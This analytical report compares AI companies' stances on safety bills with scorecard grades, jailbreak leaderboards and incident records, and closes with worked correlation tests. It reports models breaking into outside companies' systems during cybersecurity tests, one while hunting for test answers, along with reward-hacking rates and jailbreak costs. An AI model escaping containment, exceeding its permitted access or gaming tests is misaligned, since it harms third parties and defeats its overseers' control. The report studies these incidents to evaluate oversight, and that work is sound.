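Comparing AI Safety Index scores with companies' policy positions is partly circular because the index counts policy engagement as a safety indicator. This indicator is in the information sharing domain, where a company should advocate "publicly and legislatively" for stronger safety standards to earn an A. The description of an F includes messaging that undermines safety regulation. Both the index and the coding rule for policy positions also count whether a company signed the EU Code of Practice.

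The graders' comments show they used this evidence. In its summary, the institute credits Anthropic with generally positive policy engagement. Graders criticized OpenAI for opposing SB 53, for backtracking on the Illinois bill within a month, and for its connection to the super PAC Leading the Future.

The grades also reflect disputes about what a company's position was. The institute listed "no public stance" for OpenAI on SB 53 in its evidence, yet its graders counted OpenAI as an opponent. It linked Google to a trade group's opposition to that bill but listed no stance for Meta, even though CCIA, which represents Meta, also opposed it. The institute did find positions on the Illinois bill, SB 315, that the companies' policy papers don't give. Anthropic and OpenAI publicly endorsed the bill, and CCIA, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed it.

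An analyst can't remove the policy indicator alone, because the graders used no fixed weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. But they can drop the whole information-sharing domain. If the institute rounded the domain letter grades down as it did the overall grades, the other five domains average about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.2 for OpenAI, 1.8 for Google DeepMind, 1.3 for Meta and 0.6 for xAI. The companies stay in the same order, and the gaps between them barely change.

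This correction also removes useful indicators, such as how companies report serious incidents. It may be incomplete, because every grader received all of the evidence, including the pages on policy. A grader who disliked a company's lobbying might have unintentionally marked it down elsewhere.

### Graders who campaign for safety laws

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety and also campaigns on the issue. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several graders share its concerns. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded and leads Encode, a youth organization that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute also scores companies on whether they endorsed its October 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until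 scientists broadly agree it can be done safely.

Low grades help the institute argue for new laws. When it published the previous edition in December 2025, its president, Max Tegmark, blamed the results on a lack of regulation, according to Fortune (2025). Harsh grading wouldn't distort a comparison if it affected every company equally. The bigger risk is that graders are more lenient with companies that support the laws the graders want.

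Some signs suggest that this effect is small. Z.ai's chief executive signed the superintelligence statement, but the company scored only 0.88. Musk backed SB 1047, but xAI still received a failing grade, partly because graders saw a gap between what Musk says and what the company does. Anthropic came first, but one grader wrote that its retreat from its pledge to pause development had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". These examples don't rule out a modest bias in Anthropic's favor.

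Other scorecards also have conflicts of interest. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that it ranked third. Kevin Klyman, who co-wrote the transparency index, took a job at Google in October 2025, though Wan and colleagues had finalized the scores by then.

### Documents and conduct

A company that writes well about safety can score well on a scorecard based on published documents, even if its practices are poor. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are true. Stelling and colleagues warn that they may underrate a company with strong internal practices and few public documents, and overrate one that makes detailed promises and breaks them.

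xAI has been cited as an example of a broken promise. It committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card. A draft of the framework had set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for hacking ability. xAI released the final version after Grok 4 and removed the thresholds from it. Yet xAI scores 22% for identifying risks, the same as Google DeepMind, because the rating covers only the text of the companies' frameworks.

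Disclosing a practice can also hurt a company's grade. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to its own use of a new model, reporting that outsiders finished testing only after its staff had used the model widely for some time. The institute responded by advising OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use earlier. Other companies may do the same or worse, but they had published nothing on the subject to criticize.

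Graders could compare a company's documents with its conduct on only a few subjects, one of which was whistleblowing. The institute gives Meta's policy reasonable marks for quality, but graders found that the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement and suppressed dissent in other ways. They also judged that OpenAI and Google DeepMind hadn't lived up to their policies. The Business Roundtable's signatories showed a similar gap between disclosure and conduct.

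A company's failure to answer a survey is also hard to interpret. xAI didn't return the survey in 2026, for the first time since the first edition, and its score fell from 1.17 to 0.65. Missing answers probably explain part of the fall. But graders also pointed to reports that people had used Grok to make sexualized images of minors, which are evidence of harm that doesn't depend on xAI's survey answers.

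### How legal duties change what disclosure reveals

Stanford HAI concluded from the 2025 transparency scores that disclosure depended mainly on how much each company chose to prioritize it. That conclusion no longer holds for the frameworks and risk summaries that SB 53 has required since January 2026.

The AI Safety Index doesn't correct for this change. The institute gave graders a list of the relevant legal duties as background, but its grading scale gives a company the same credit for a document whether or not the law requires it. All five main companies published or updated frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Meta's more detailed framework, which the institute praises, may therefore be the result of legal compliance as much as a new interest in safety.

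The threat of a fine makes some statements more believable, but it may also make frameworks vaguer, since a promise to act "as appropriate" is hard to break. Stelling and colleagues note that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, and that it is still unclear what would violate SB 53. A vague framework written after 2025 could therefore reflect either carelessness about safety or legal caution at a careful company.

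Safety practices that go beyond the law still reflect a company's choice. Anthropic, for instance, published a separate compliance framework in December 2025 but kept its older policy, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls voluntary. The parts of that policy that go further than the compliance framework are better evidence of what Anthropic wants to do. They will lose some of their value as evidence if legislators copy them into law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that company frameworks already served as a foundation for the California, New York and EU rules.

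Several other disclosures also go beyond what SB 53 requires:

- **System prompts**, the standing instructions a company gives a model in its products. Anthropic publishes its prompts and xAI has released some. The institute found none from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta.
- **Behavior specifications**, which describe how a company wants its models to act. Anthropic and OpenAI publish detailed ones. Meta has promised one.
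- **Reports to the G7's Hiroshima AI Process**, a voluntary questionnaire about safety and governance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google completed it, but Meta and xAI did not.

Anthropic was less cooperative than some other companies on at least one voluntary measure, the 2025 transparency index. OpenAI, Google and Meta submitted reports on their own models, while researchers had to prepare the reports on Anthropic and xAI, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

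### Mistral's objection

The French developer Mistral came last in the AI Safety Index, with 0.33. It told Axios that the index penalizes companies that let others download their models' weights. In its view, businesses that use an open model decide how to adapt it and can add the safety controls they need. A test of the model alone therefore does not measure some of the protection that users get. Mistral also argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk.

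The objection has some force. Companies score higher on one indicator if they stop users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, but they have far less control over this once they have released the weights. A rating of the developer's behavior also gives no credit for the outside scrutiny that open weights allow.

But most of Mistral's failing grades have little to do with open weights. It didn't return the survey, and it hadn't published the safety framework it promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Alibaba and Z.ai also release open models, but both earned a C- for current harms, while Mistral got an F. Outside the index, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open models did worst on a tracker of how models behave when they act autonomously. Mistral could reply that a business would add controls before using such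 a model, but a criminal who downloads it would not.

### Why the scores are still usable

Despite these faults, scorecards are better evidence than a company's description of itself. The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI publish the evidence behind their ratings, so readers can check them. Their results are also broadly similar, even though they use different questions.

| Company | AI Safety Index | Index without information sharing (estimate) | SaferAI frameworks | White House commitments |
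|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.5 | 34% | At least 60% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.2 | 33% | 83% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.8 | 20% | At least 60% (Google) |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.3 | 21% | At least 60% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.6 | 16% | Did not sign |

Anthropic and OpenAI are above xAI in both rankings that cover all five companies. The order of the top two is less certain, since OpenAI leads on the White House commitments and would lead SaferAI's ratings if they excluded governance. The frameworks of Google DeepMind and Meta are also hard to rank against each other. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead because it commits more clearly to modeling risks and monitoring its models after release, while Google's framework often leaves the company room not to act.

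AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, rates Meta very differently than SaferAI does. It counts research and other activity outside the frameworks, and gave Google DeepMind 20% overall and Meta 5%. On planning for dangerous capabilities that might arrive soon, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 14%, and OpenAI, Meta and xAI 0%.

The agreement between scorecards is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share sources and people. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade frameworks, and Stein-Perlman's records to grade research. Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the White House study and the transparency index. If these groups all overlook something that companies keep private, comparing their scores won't reveal it.

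The risk-assessment grade is the AI Safety Index's best single measure of testing to compare with policy positions, because it contains no policy indicator and covers tests that companies have run on actual models. However, the grade is coarse: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind score higher than Meta and xAI, but all three have the same grade despite taking very different positions on SB 1047 and federal preemption.

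## Measuring security and safeguards

A company can test a model thoroughly and still protect it badly. Security prevents people from stealing the model's weights and stops the model from accessing computers it shouldn't. Safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests and filtering its answers, make it harder to misuse. Outsiders can test safeguards by trying to get past them, but they see very little of a company's security, so security is the hardest safety practice to compare with a policy position.

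### Weak security or secret security

Wang and colleagues found that 16 companies averaged 17% on the White House promise to protect model weights. The researchers looked for evidence of cybersecurity practices for the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees can access the weights. Eleven companies, including Meta, scored zero, while the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) averaged a little over 50%.

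A company with strong security can still score zero, because the study counted only public documents. Keeping security details secret can be sensible, since publishing them could help an attacker. Some zeros also matter little, either because the company mostly doesn't develop models or because the promise covered only proprietary and unreleased weights, which excludes the Llama models that Meta gave away.

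The Future of Life Institute says it can't assess what companies invest in protecting model weights because they rarely disclose this information. Its index instead covers how companies assess the cybersecurity risks that their models create.

Companies could remove some of this doubt without helping attackers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data, and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. This is more than most developers disclose, but Anthropic doesn't give the number of accounts before or after the cut. If it gave both numbers to an outside auditor who publicly confirmed them, its claim about the cut would be much stronger evidence.

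The absence of reported thefts is weak evidence of good security. A company may not notice that someone has copied its model weights, and even if it does, the state laws might not require it to report the theft.

OpenAI's security became partly visible by accident in July 2026, when its own models broke into its internal systems during testing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. This is evidence that the security itself was weak, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's security was worse than other companies', because nobody has seen inside their systems in a similar way.

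### Testing safeguards from outside

FAR.AI, an AI research nonprofit in Berkeley, tested the safeguards of four models under identical conditions and published the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its researchers studied known jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past safeguards, and built software that combined elements of these jailbreaks into a wide range of attacks. They then ran several hundred thousand prompts. They called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biological or cyber attacks, and estimated how much an attacker using their software would spend to find one.

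| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 for every area tested, $24 for cyber attacks alone |

Unlike the AI Safety Index's risk-assessment grade, these results separate Google from Anthropic and OpenAI. They are also good evidence of what each company chose to do, because Google and xAI didn't need a scientific breakthrough to do better. According to FAR.AI, every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, and other developers already use defenses against each class.

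The leaderboard has no result for Meta. FAR.AI also warns that it left some attacks out of the test, so it isn't certifying the top two models as secure. The prices are for an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

Other outside tests give similar results. F5 (2026), which sells security products and so has an interest in the subject, ranked Claude Fable 5 first for security in August and Grok 4.5 last. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers newer models. In November 2026, its attacks seeking help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of succeeding on the first attempt against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

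A model could pass all such tests by refusing to answer anything. On 1 December, *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced an index meant to correct for this by also measuring whether models answer harmless requests.

### When models broke into real systems

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI and Anthropic had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, so their incidents are evidence of how well they contained and monitored their models, not of how safe their released products were.

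| Company | When it happened | How it came to light | Time from learning of it to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | The victim detected the attack and went public; OpenAI later traced it to its own models | One day |
| Anthropic | January, and from April | Its own review, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Six days for three incidents; up to several weeks for the fourth |
| Meta | Not known | A press report citing unnamed sources | Not known |
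| Google | May | A press report | About seven weeks |

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while looking for the answers to a test of hacking ability. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's own security alert came three days later, and OpenAI connected the attack to its models on 20 July. It disclosed its role the next day.

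That was fast, but OpenAI had missed earlier chances to prevent the attack. In late May, one of its teams saw a model use an unauthorized message board and reach the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't understand the significance of this. OpenAI made some repairs and restarted the tests, and within days the models had gained access to Hugging Face's systems.

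**Anthropic** began searching its own records of 141,006 test runs on 23 July, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found three incidents the next day and published them on 30 July. The two victims it had managed to reach by then hadn't noticed anything. In August, Anthropic discovered that its search had missed some test runs, including one from January that contained a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

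**Google**, by contrast, learned of its case at the end of July and decided that it didn't have to tell the public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed the incident in September, after The Wall Street Journal reported it. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, writes that the security firm Irregular ran the test and that Gemini reportedly took no information. Irregular also built the tests in Anthropic's first three incidents, and Anthropic alerted the firm on 27 July. Google may therefore have learned of its case because Anthropic had looked for such incidents, though the only evidence for this is the timing.

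The Information made Meta's case public, citing people familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*. A Meta spokesperson confirmed it to Fortune (2026) and promised a full retrospective. On NPR, reporter Huo Jingnan called Meta's statement "very brief and vague" (Huo, 2026, *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*).

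OpenAI and Anthropic published long lists of changes. OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed some training and tightened access to model weights. Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and built a monitor that can block a model's escape attempt before it runs. It also asked outside testers to confirm, before every test, that the model can't reach the internet unless the test requires it. These lists are the companies' own statements, so it matters how much of them outsiders could check.

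METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the outside review of OpenAI's case. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI for six days. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), notes in a summary that OpenAI set the period under review as 7 to 13 July. This period leaves out the warning signs in May and most of the later break-in at OpenAI itself.

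Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It runs for at least eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. But OpenAI's review had already led to a published report when Anthropic announced this agreement, and the public benefits little from investigators' access until they publish their findings.

### Why a careful company can look worse

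Public incident counts are subject to reporting bias because they depend on what share of incidents were discovered and what share of those became public, as well as on how many happened. Suppose a careful company has 5 incidents, finds 4 and publishes all 4, while a careless one has 20, finds 4 and publishes 1. The careless company would look safer, although it had four times as many incidents.

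Anthropic's incident count rose from three to four because it kept searching. If it had stopped in July, it would have scored higher on a scorecard that subtracts points for each incident. Google would have had no incidents on its record if no journalist had found out about its case.

Counts can also mislead when nobody knows how many tests each model took. The newsletter TechLetters summarized a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which models took unauthorized actions online in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Without the number of runs for each model, these figures don't show which one took such actions more often. Anthropic's July review does give the total number of runs. Six of the 141,006 runs led to a break-in, a rough rate of one in 23,500, but that rate was too low because the search had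 missed some runs.

Reporting bias doesn't excuse every bad record. A company with many known incidents may simply be careless, and outsiders discover some incidents whatever the company does. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes how researchers found 18,000 posts on a German message board by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. (Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor.)

A legal duty to disclose incidents would reduce the bias, because companies could no longer choose which ones to reveal. In a letter to Meta on 7 August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal disclosure obligations, along with standards for testing and containing models.

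### Scoring the response

Until such a duty exists, a fairer rule is to score how a company responds to an incident and ignore how many it reports. It could give one point for each "yes" to these questions:

1. Did the company discover the incident before a victim, a journalist or another outsider did?
2. Did it tell the public within 30 days of learning about it, and before the press did?
3. Did it publish enough detail for outsiders to judge the cause and the damage?
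4. Did independent investigators check its account and publish their findings?
5. Had it acted on any earlier warning signs?

Anthropic earns the first three points for the incidents it found itself. The fourth depends on METR's report, and the fifth should not be decided before the report either. OpenAI earns the second, third and fourth, though awarding the fourth is generous because the review was so narrow. It loses the first because Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and the fifth because it missed signs in May. Google earns neither of the first two points. Meta loses the second but could earn the third with its promised retrospective.

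The score should be based on the company's latest report, because first reports are often incomplete and may be too favorable to the company. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which models don't act as their developer intends. It withdrew that description in September after finding that the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had acted recklessly. A week after its first report, OpenAI (2026) added that its models had used accounts on four other services.

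A company with careless security could still do well under this rule if its incident reports were excellent, so analysts should record the damage from each incident separately. Axios reported that OpenAI's models ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code. In the worst of the three incidents that Anthropic first reported, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

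A company with no known incidents should be left unscored rather than given full marks. xAI, for example, isn't among the four companies that confirmed a break-in, which could mean that its models never escaped, that it didn't look, or that it didn't tell anyone. xAI could earn credit by publishing the results of a search like Anthropic's, including how many runs it checked, even if it found nothing.

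The July 2026 AI Safety Index already includes an indicator for how companies respond to serious incidents. But the institute gathered its evidence before any of these four companies' cases became public, so the index's grades don't reflect them.

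## Comparing companies in a worked test

An analyst can score each company's policy positions and safety practice separately, then check whether the companies that support safety laws are also more careful. The correlations below are original calculations from the positions and scores described above, not published results. They test only whether positions and practice are correlated, which is the weakest version of the claim that positions predict practice.

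### The calculation

The test uses three state bills: SB 1047, SB 53 and SB 315. It leaves out the EU Code of Practice because the AI Safety Index already gives companies credit for signing it, so a signature would count as both a policy position and a safety practice. It also leaves out the RAISE Act, because no company took a formal position of its own on it, and federal preemption, because a company's position depends on what the federal law would contain.

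The coding rule gives Anthropic and OpenAI +1 each for endorsing SB 315. Google and Meta each get −0.5 because a trade association that represents them opposed the bill, and xAI gets 0. Google, xAI and Meta did not respond to requests for comment about it, according to a news report on longform.social.

| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | SB 315 | Total | Rank by position | Index score | Rank by score |
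|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0 | +1 | +1 | +2 | 1 | 2.66 | 1 |
| OpenAI | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.28 | 2 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.65 | 5 |
| Meta | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 4 | 1.32 | 4 |
| Google | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | 5 | 2.01 | 3 |

OpenAI and xAI tie for second place on positions, so each gets the average of ranks 2 and 3.

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). To calculate it, subtract the average rank, 3, from every rank, multiply each company's two results together and add up the products. In the order of the table:

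(−2)(−2) + (−0.5)(−1) + (−0.5)(2) + (1)(1) + (2)(0) = 4.5

The squared differences add up to 9.5 in the position column and 10 in the score column. Dividing 4.5 by √(9.5 × 10) gives a correlation of 0.46.

The correlation of 0.46 is moderately positive, but chance could easily produce it. Five companies can be ranked in 120 orders, and 26 of those would match the positions at least this well, so a correlation this high or higher would turn up about 22% of the time if positions had nothing to do with practice. Researchers usually want that figure to be 5% or lower before they treat a result as more than luck.

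Google and xAI account for most of the mismatch. Google has the lowest total score on policy positions but the third-best safety score, while xAI ties for second on positions and comes last on safety.

### How easily the result changes

| Change to the test | Correlation | Chance of a result at least this high |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.46 | 26 in 120 (22%) |
| Count Musk's post on SB 1047 as xAI's position | 0.30 | 41 in 120 (34%) |
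| Count OpenAI's letter to Newsom as opposition to SB 53 | 0.30 | 41 in 120 (34%) |
| Ignore trade associations | 0.45 | 36 in 120 (30%) |
| Leave out xAI | 0.80 | 4 in 24 (17%) |
| Leave out Anthropic | −0.11 | 14 in 24 (58%) |
| Use SB 1047 only | −0.16 | 80 in 120 (67%) |
| Use SB 53 only | 0.53 | 28 in 120 (23%) |
| Use SB 315 only | 0.63 | 20 in 120 (17%) |
| Use the risk-assessment grade instead of the overall score | 0.06 | 66 in 120 (55%) |

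The correlation depends somewhat on how the disputed positions are coded. It ranges from 0.21 to 0.53 across all combinations of the alternative codings given earlier for SB 1047 and SB 53. Taking every position from the evidence sheet of the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, gives a correlation of 0.30. The sheet lists Musk's post under xAI, records Meta as lobbying against SB 1047 and describes Anthropic as cautiously supporting the bill.

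The choice of bills can also change the result. In April 2026, weeks before SB 315 appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing Illinois bills on what should happen when AI causes a catastrophe (Munis, 2026). If that dispute were added to the test and OpenAI scored −1 for its position, the correlation would again be 0.30. Adding the RAISE Act, preemption and the EU code to the three bills gives 0.40.

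Leaving companies out changes the result much more. There is a good argument for dropping xAI, because its zeros reflect silence rather than neutrality, and doing so raises the correlation to 0.80. But the same reasoning applies to Meta, which took no clear position of its own on any of the three bills. Without Meta, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google remain, and their positions and scores are in the same order, so the correlation is 1. This is very weak evidence, because three companies would line up this way by chance one time in six.

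But the relationship disappears if Anthropic is excluded. Much of the apparent link between positions and practice therefore comes from Anthropic ranking first on both lists.

The index's own treatment of policy is a smaller problem. Removing the information-sharing domain leaves the five companies in the same order, so none of the correlations with the overall score change. The results depend more on which safety practice the analyst measures. The risk-assessment grade has almost no correlation with policy positions, since Google shares the top grade despite having the lowest position total. SaferAI's ratings of written frameworks have a correlation of 0.56 with policy positions.

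### Which positions came before the scores

A position can predict practice only if the company took it first. Lawmakers announced SB 315 on 13 May 2026, according to Capitol News Illinois. The institute stopped collecting evidence for its index on 3 June and sent the evidence to its graders the same day. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore endorsed the bill at most three weeks before the grading began. The graders could also read about the endorsements in the evidence sheet.

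SB 1047 provides a fairer test of prediction because the companies took their positions on it nearly two years before the safety scores came out. The correlation between those positions and the scores is −0.16, or −0.22 if Musk's post counts as xAI's position and Meta counts as an opponent. Under either coding, Anthropic and xAI had the most favorable positions on the bill, but their safety scores were at opposite ends of the group. Combining SB 1047 with SB 53, on which companies took positions around September 2025, gives a correlation of 0.21. A correlation at least that high would occur by chance 38% of the time.

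Among the three bills, the correlation is weakest for SB 1047, the strictest, and strongest for SB 53. This is the reverse of what we would expect if endorsements were costly signals. The results fit better with companies endorsing what they already do, but the differences between the correlations are too uncertain to prove it. SB 1047 may also have been so strict that even a careful company had reason to oppose it.

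SB 315 was a fairly safe bill to support, although its added audit requirement meant that endorsing it carried some burden. Legislators were seeking a "de facto" national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists, according to Capitol News Illinois. The Illinois House passed the bill unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously, according to Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

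### Repeating the test with attacks on models

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* measures practice through FAR.AI's attacks on four models rather than through documents the companies wrote. FAR.AI published the results in July 2026, after companies had taken positions on SB 315.

| Company | SB 1047 | SB 315 | FAR.AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0 | +1 | Held |
| OpenAI | −1 | +1 | Held |
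| Google | −1 | −0.5 | Broke |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | Broke |

The models from the two companies that endorsed SB 315 held, and the other two models broke. There are six ways to choose two companies out of four, so this split would happen by chance one time in six. Positions on SB 1047 don't predict the test results. Anthropic and xAI have the same score on that bill but opposite test results, and so do OpenAI and Google.

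Even the perfect split doesn't show that the endorsements predicted anything that earlier testing couldn't have. According to FAR.AI, the strongest safeguards it tested came from more than a year of steady investment, so Anthropic and OpenAI must have begun the work long before SB 315 existed. Someone who had tested their models in early 2026 might have expected the July results without knowing the companies' positions.

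The endorsers also did better in tests of newer models. Gray Swan found that attacks seeking help with biological weapons had a 2.9% chance of succeeding on the first attempt against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. It also tests for reward hacking, in which an AI agent uses a shortcut to score well without doing its task properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

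Seven models from two companies are much weaker evidence than seven companies would be, because a developer often uses the same training methods for several models. Results can also differ widely within one company. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, while Faisal reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A comparison that used only one Google model would depend heavily on which one the analyst picked.

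Other tests find no difference between companies. In spring 2026 the U.S. Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and obtained feasible attack plans from each in under 12 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). The office didn't specify in its summary which platform produced which plan, so no one can use it to rank the companies. The results do show that a company can do better than xAI or Google on FAR.AI's test and still be far from safe against a determined person.

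### How many companies a reliable test would need

With five companies and no ties, only a correlation of 0.9 or 1 is significant at the 5% level. Identical rankings give a correlation of 1 and occur by chance once in 120 times. Swapping one pair of neighboring companies gives 0.9, and there are four such swaps, so the chance of 0.9 or higher is 5 in 120, or 4.2%. A correlation of 0.8 is not significant, because the chance of 0.8 or higher is 8 in 120, or 6.7%.

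These figures count only results in the predicted direction. An analyst who also wanted to test whether supporters of safety laws are less careful would have to double the figures, and then only a perfect match would pass.

A test this small can therefore miss a relationship that really exists. Suppose the true correlation among frontier developers is 0.5, which would be useful to a legislator. A standard approximation gives the number of companies needed to have an 80% chance of detecting it, using a test at the 5% level that looks in both directions:

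n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.549)² + 3 ≈ 29

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The 0.549 is the correlation of 0.5 after a transformation that makes its random variation easier to calculate. A test for a correlation only in the expected direction would need about 24 companies.

There are fewer than 29 frontier developers. SB 315 applies to perhaps a dozen companies, according to the law firm Akerman. Even if all twelve took a clear position and had a safety score, by the same formula a test would reliably detect only correlations of about 0.73 or higher. The AI Safety Index covers nine companies, but its evidence sheet lists positions on American state bills for only the five compared here.

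Adding more bills makes the measure of each company's position more reliable, but the number of companies stays the same. Three bills and five companies give fifteen scores, but these aren't fifteen independent tests, because a company that dislikes regulation will probably oppose several bills for the same reason.

The correlation of 0.46 is also very imprecise. A rough 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −0.7 to 0.95, so the true relationship could be strongly positive, strongly negative, or absent. The result gives equally little support to the claim that companies' positions predict their practices and to the view that those positions are meaningless.

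### What else could cause a correlation

Even a strong correlation in a larger sample wouldn't show that a company's position reveals how careful it is, because something else about the company could affect both.

**Size and other businesses.** Google and Meta are much larger than Anthropic and OpenAI and earn most of their money outside frontier AI. They have long-standing reasons to resist state regulation of technology and belong to associations that oppose many kinds of bills, so some of their negative position scores may reflect their advertising or other business interests. Size can also raise a safety score, because a large company can hire more people to test models and write documents, but it can't explain why Anthropic and OpenAI both rank above Google.

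Open weights can make a company look worse on both measures. A developer that lets people download its models has more to lose from a law that holds it responsible for what users do with them. Its models may also do worse in safety tests, as in the tracker described by Whitehead, because anyone can run them without the developer's filters. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services but runs open models locally, without systems that screen for harmful content. This is a sensible way to measure what a motivated attacker could do, but a less fair way to measure the developer's effort. Artificial Analysis also charts open models separately, which allows a fairer comparison.

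This affects Meta most. It took its position on SB 1047 when it was best known for the downloadable Llama models, while the 2026 index graded it on a newer model, Muse Spark. Its business interests may have changed since 2024.

Founders' beliefs are the confounder closest to what people hope to learn from a company's position. If a founder's worry about catastrophes led a company both to support safety laws and to test more, its position would help predict the testing without causing it. But beliefs alone don't distinguish these companies very well. The leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and two co-founders of xAI signed a 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, according to the Future of Life Institute, and Musk was calling AI humanity's biggest existential threat as early as 2014. Yet the three companies' safety scores range from 0.65 to 2.28.

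Regression, the usual way to adjust for differences like these, can't work here because there are only five companies. A model that explains safety scores by policy position, size, open weights and other businesses has four coefficients and a constant, which makes five numbers to fit five scores. Unless two of the explanations overlap completely, it will match any set of scores exactly, even random ones. Comparing each company with its own past is a better way to remove differences that stay fixed, such as who founded it.

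### Is what companies say "an unreliable proxy"?

The Future of Life Institute concludes, more confidently than these correlations justify, that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice." It bases this conclusion on the judgment that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI.

Much of the evidence for this compares what leaders say with how their companies behave in politics. Two years after suggesting licenses for powerful models, Altman told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has compared the risks of AI to climate change, while graders found Google "largely uncooperative on policy". These examples are good reasons not to infer a company's position on a bill from its leader's general warnings, but they are little help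 in judging whether that position predicts how well the company tests its models.

Google's rhetoric also depends on who is speaking. While Hassabis was warning about AI, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in Paris in 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out. His remark fits Google's lobbying quite well, so an analyst who treated Pichai, not Hassabis, as the voice of the company might find no gap between its rhetoric and its lobbying.

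The evidence on promises and conduct supports the institute's finding more directly. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Anyone who relied on those pledges in 2024 to predict the companies' conduct would have been wrong about all four, including Anthropic, which the institute doesn't name in its finding about rhetoric. Several companies' whistleblowing records also don't match their policies, which further supports the finding.

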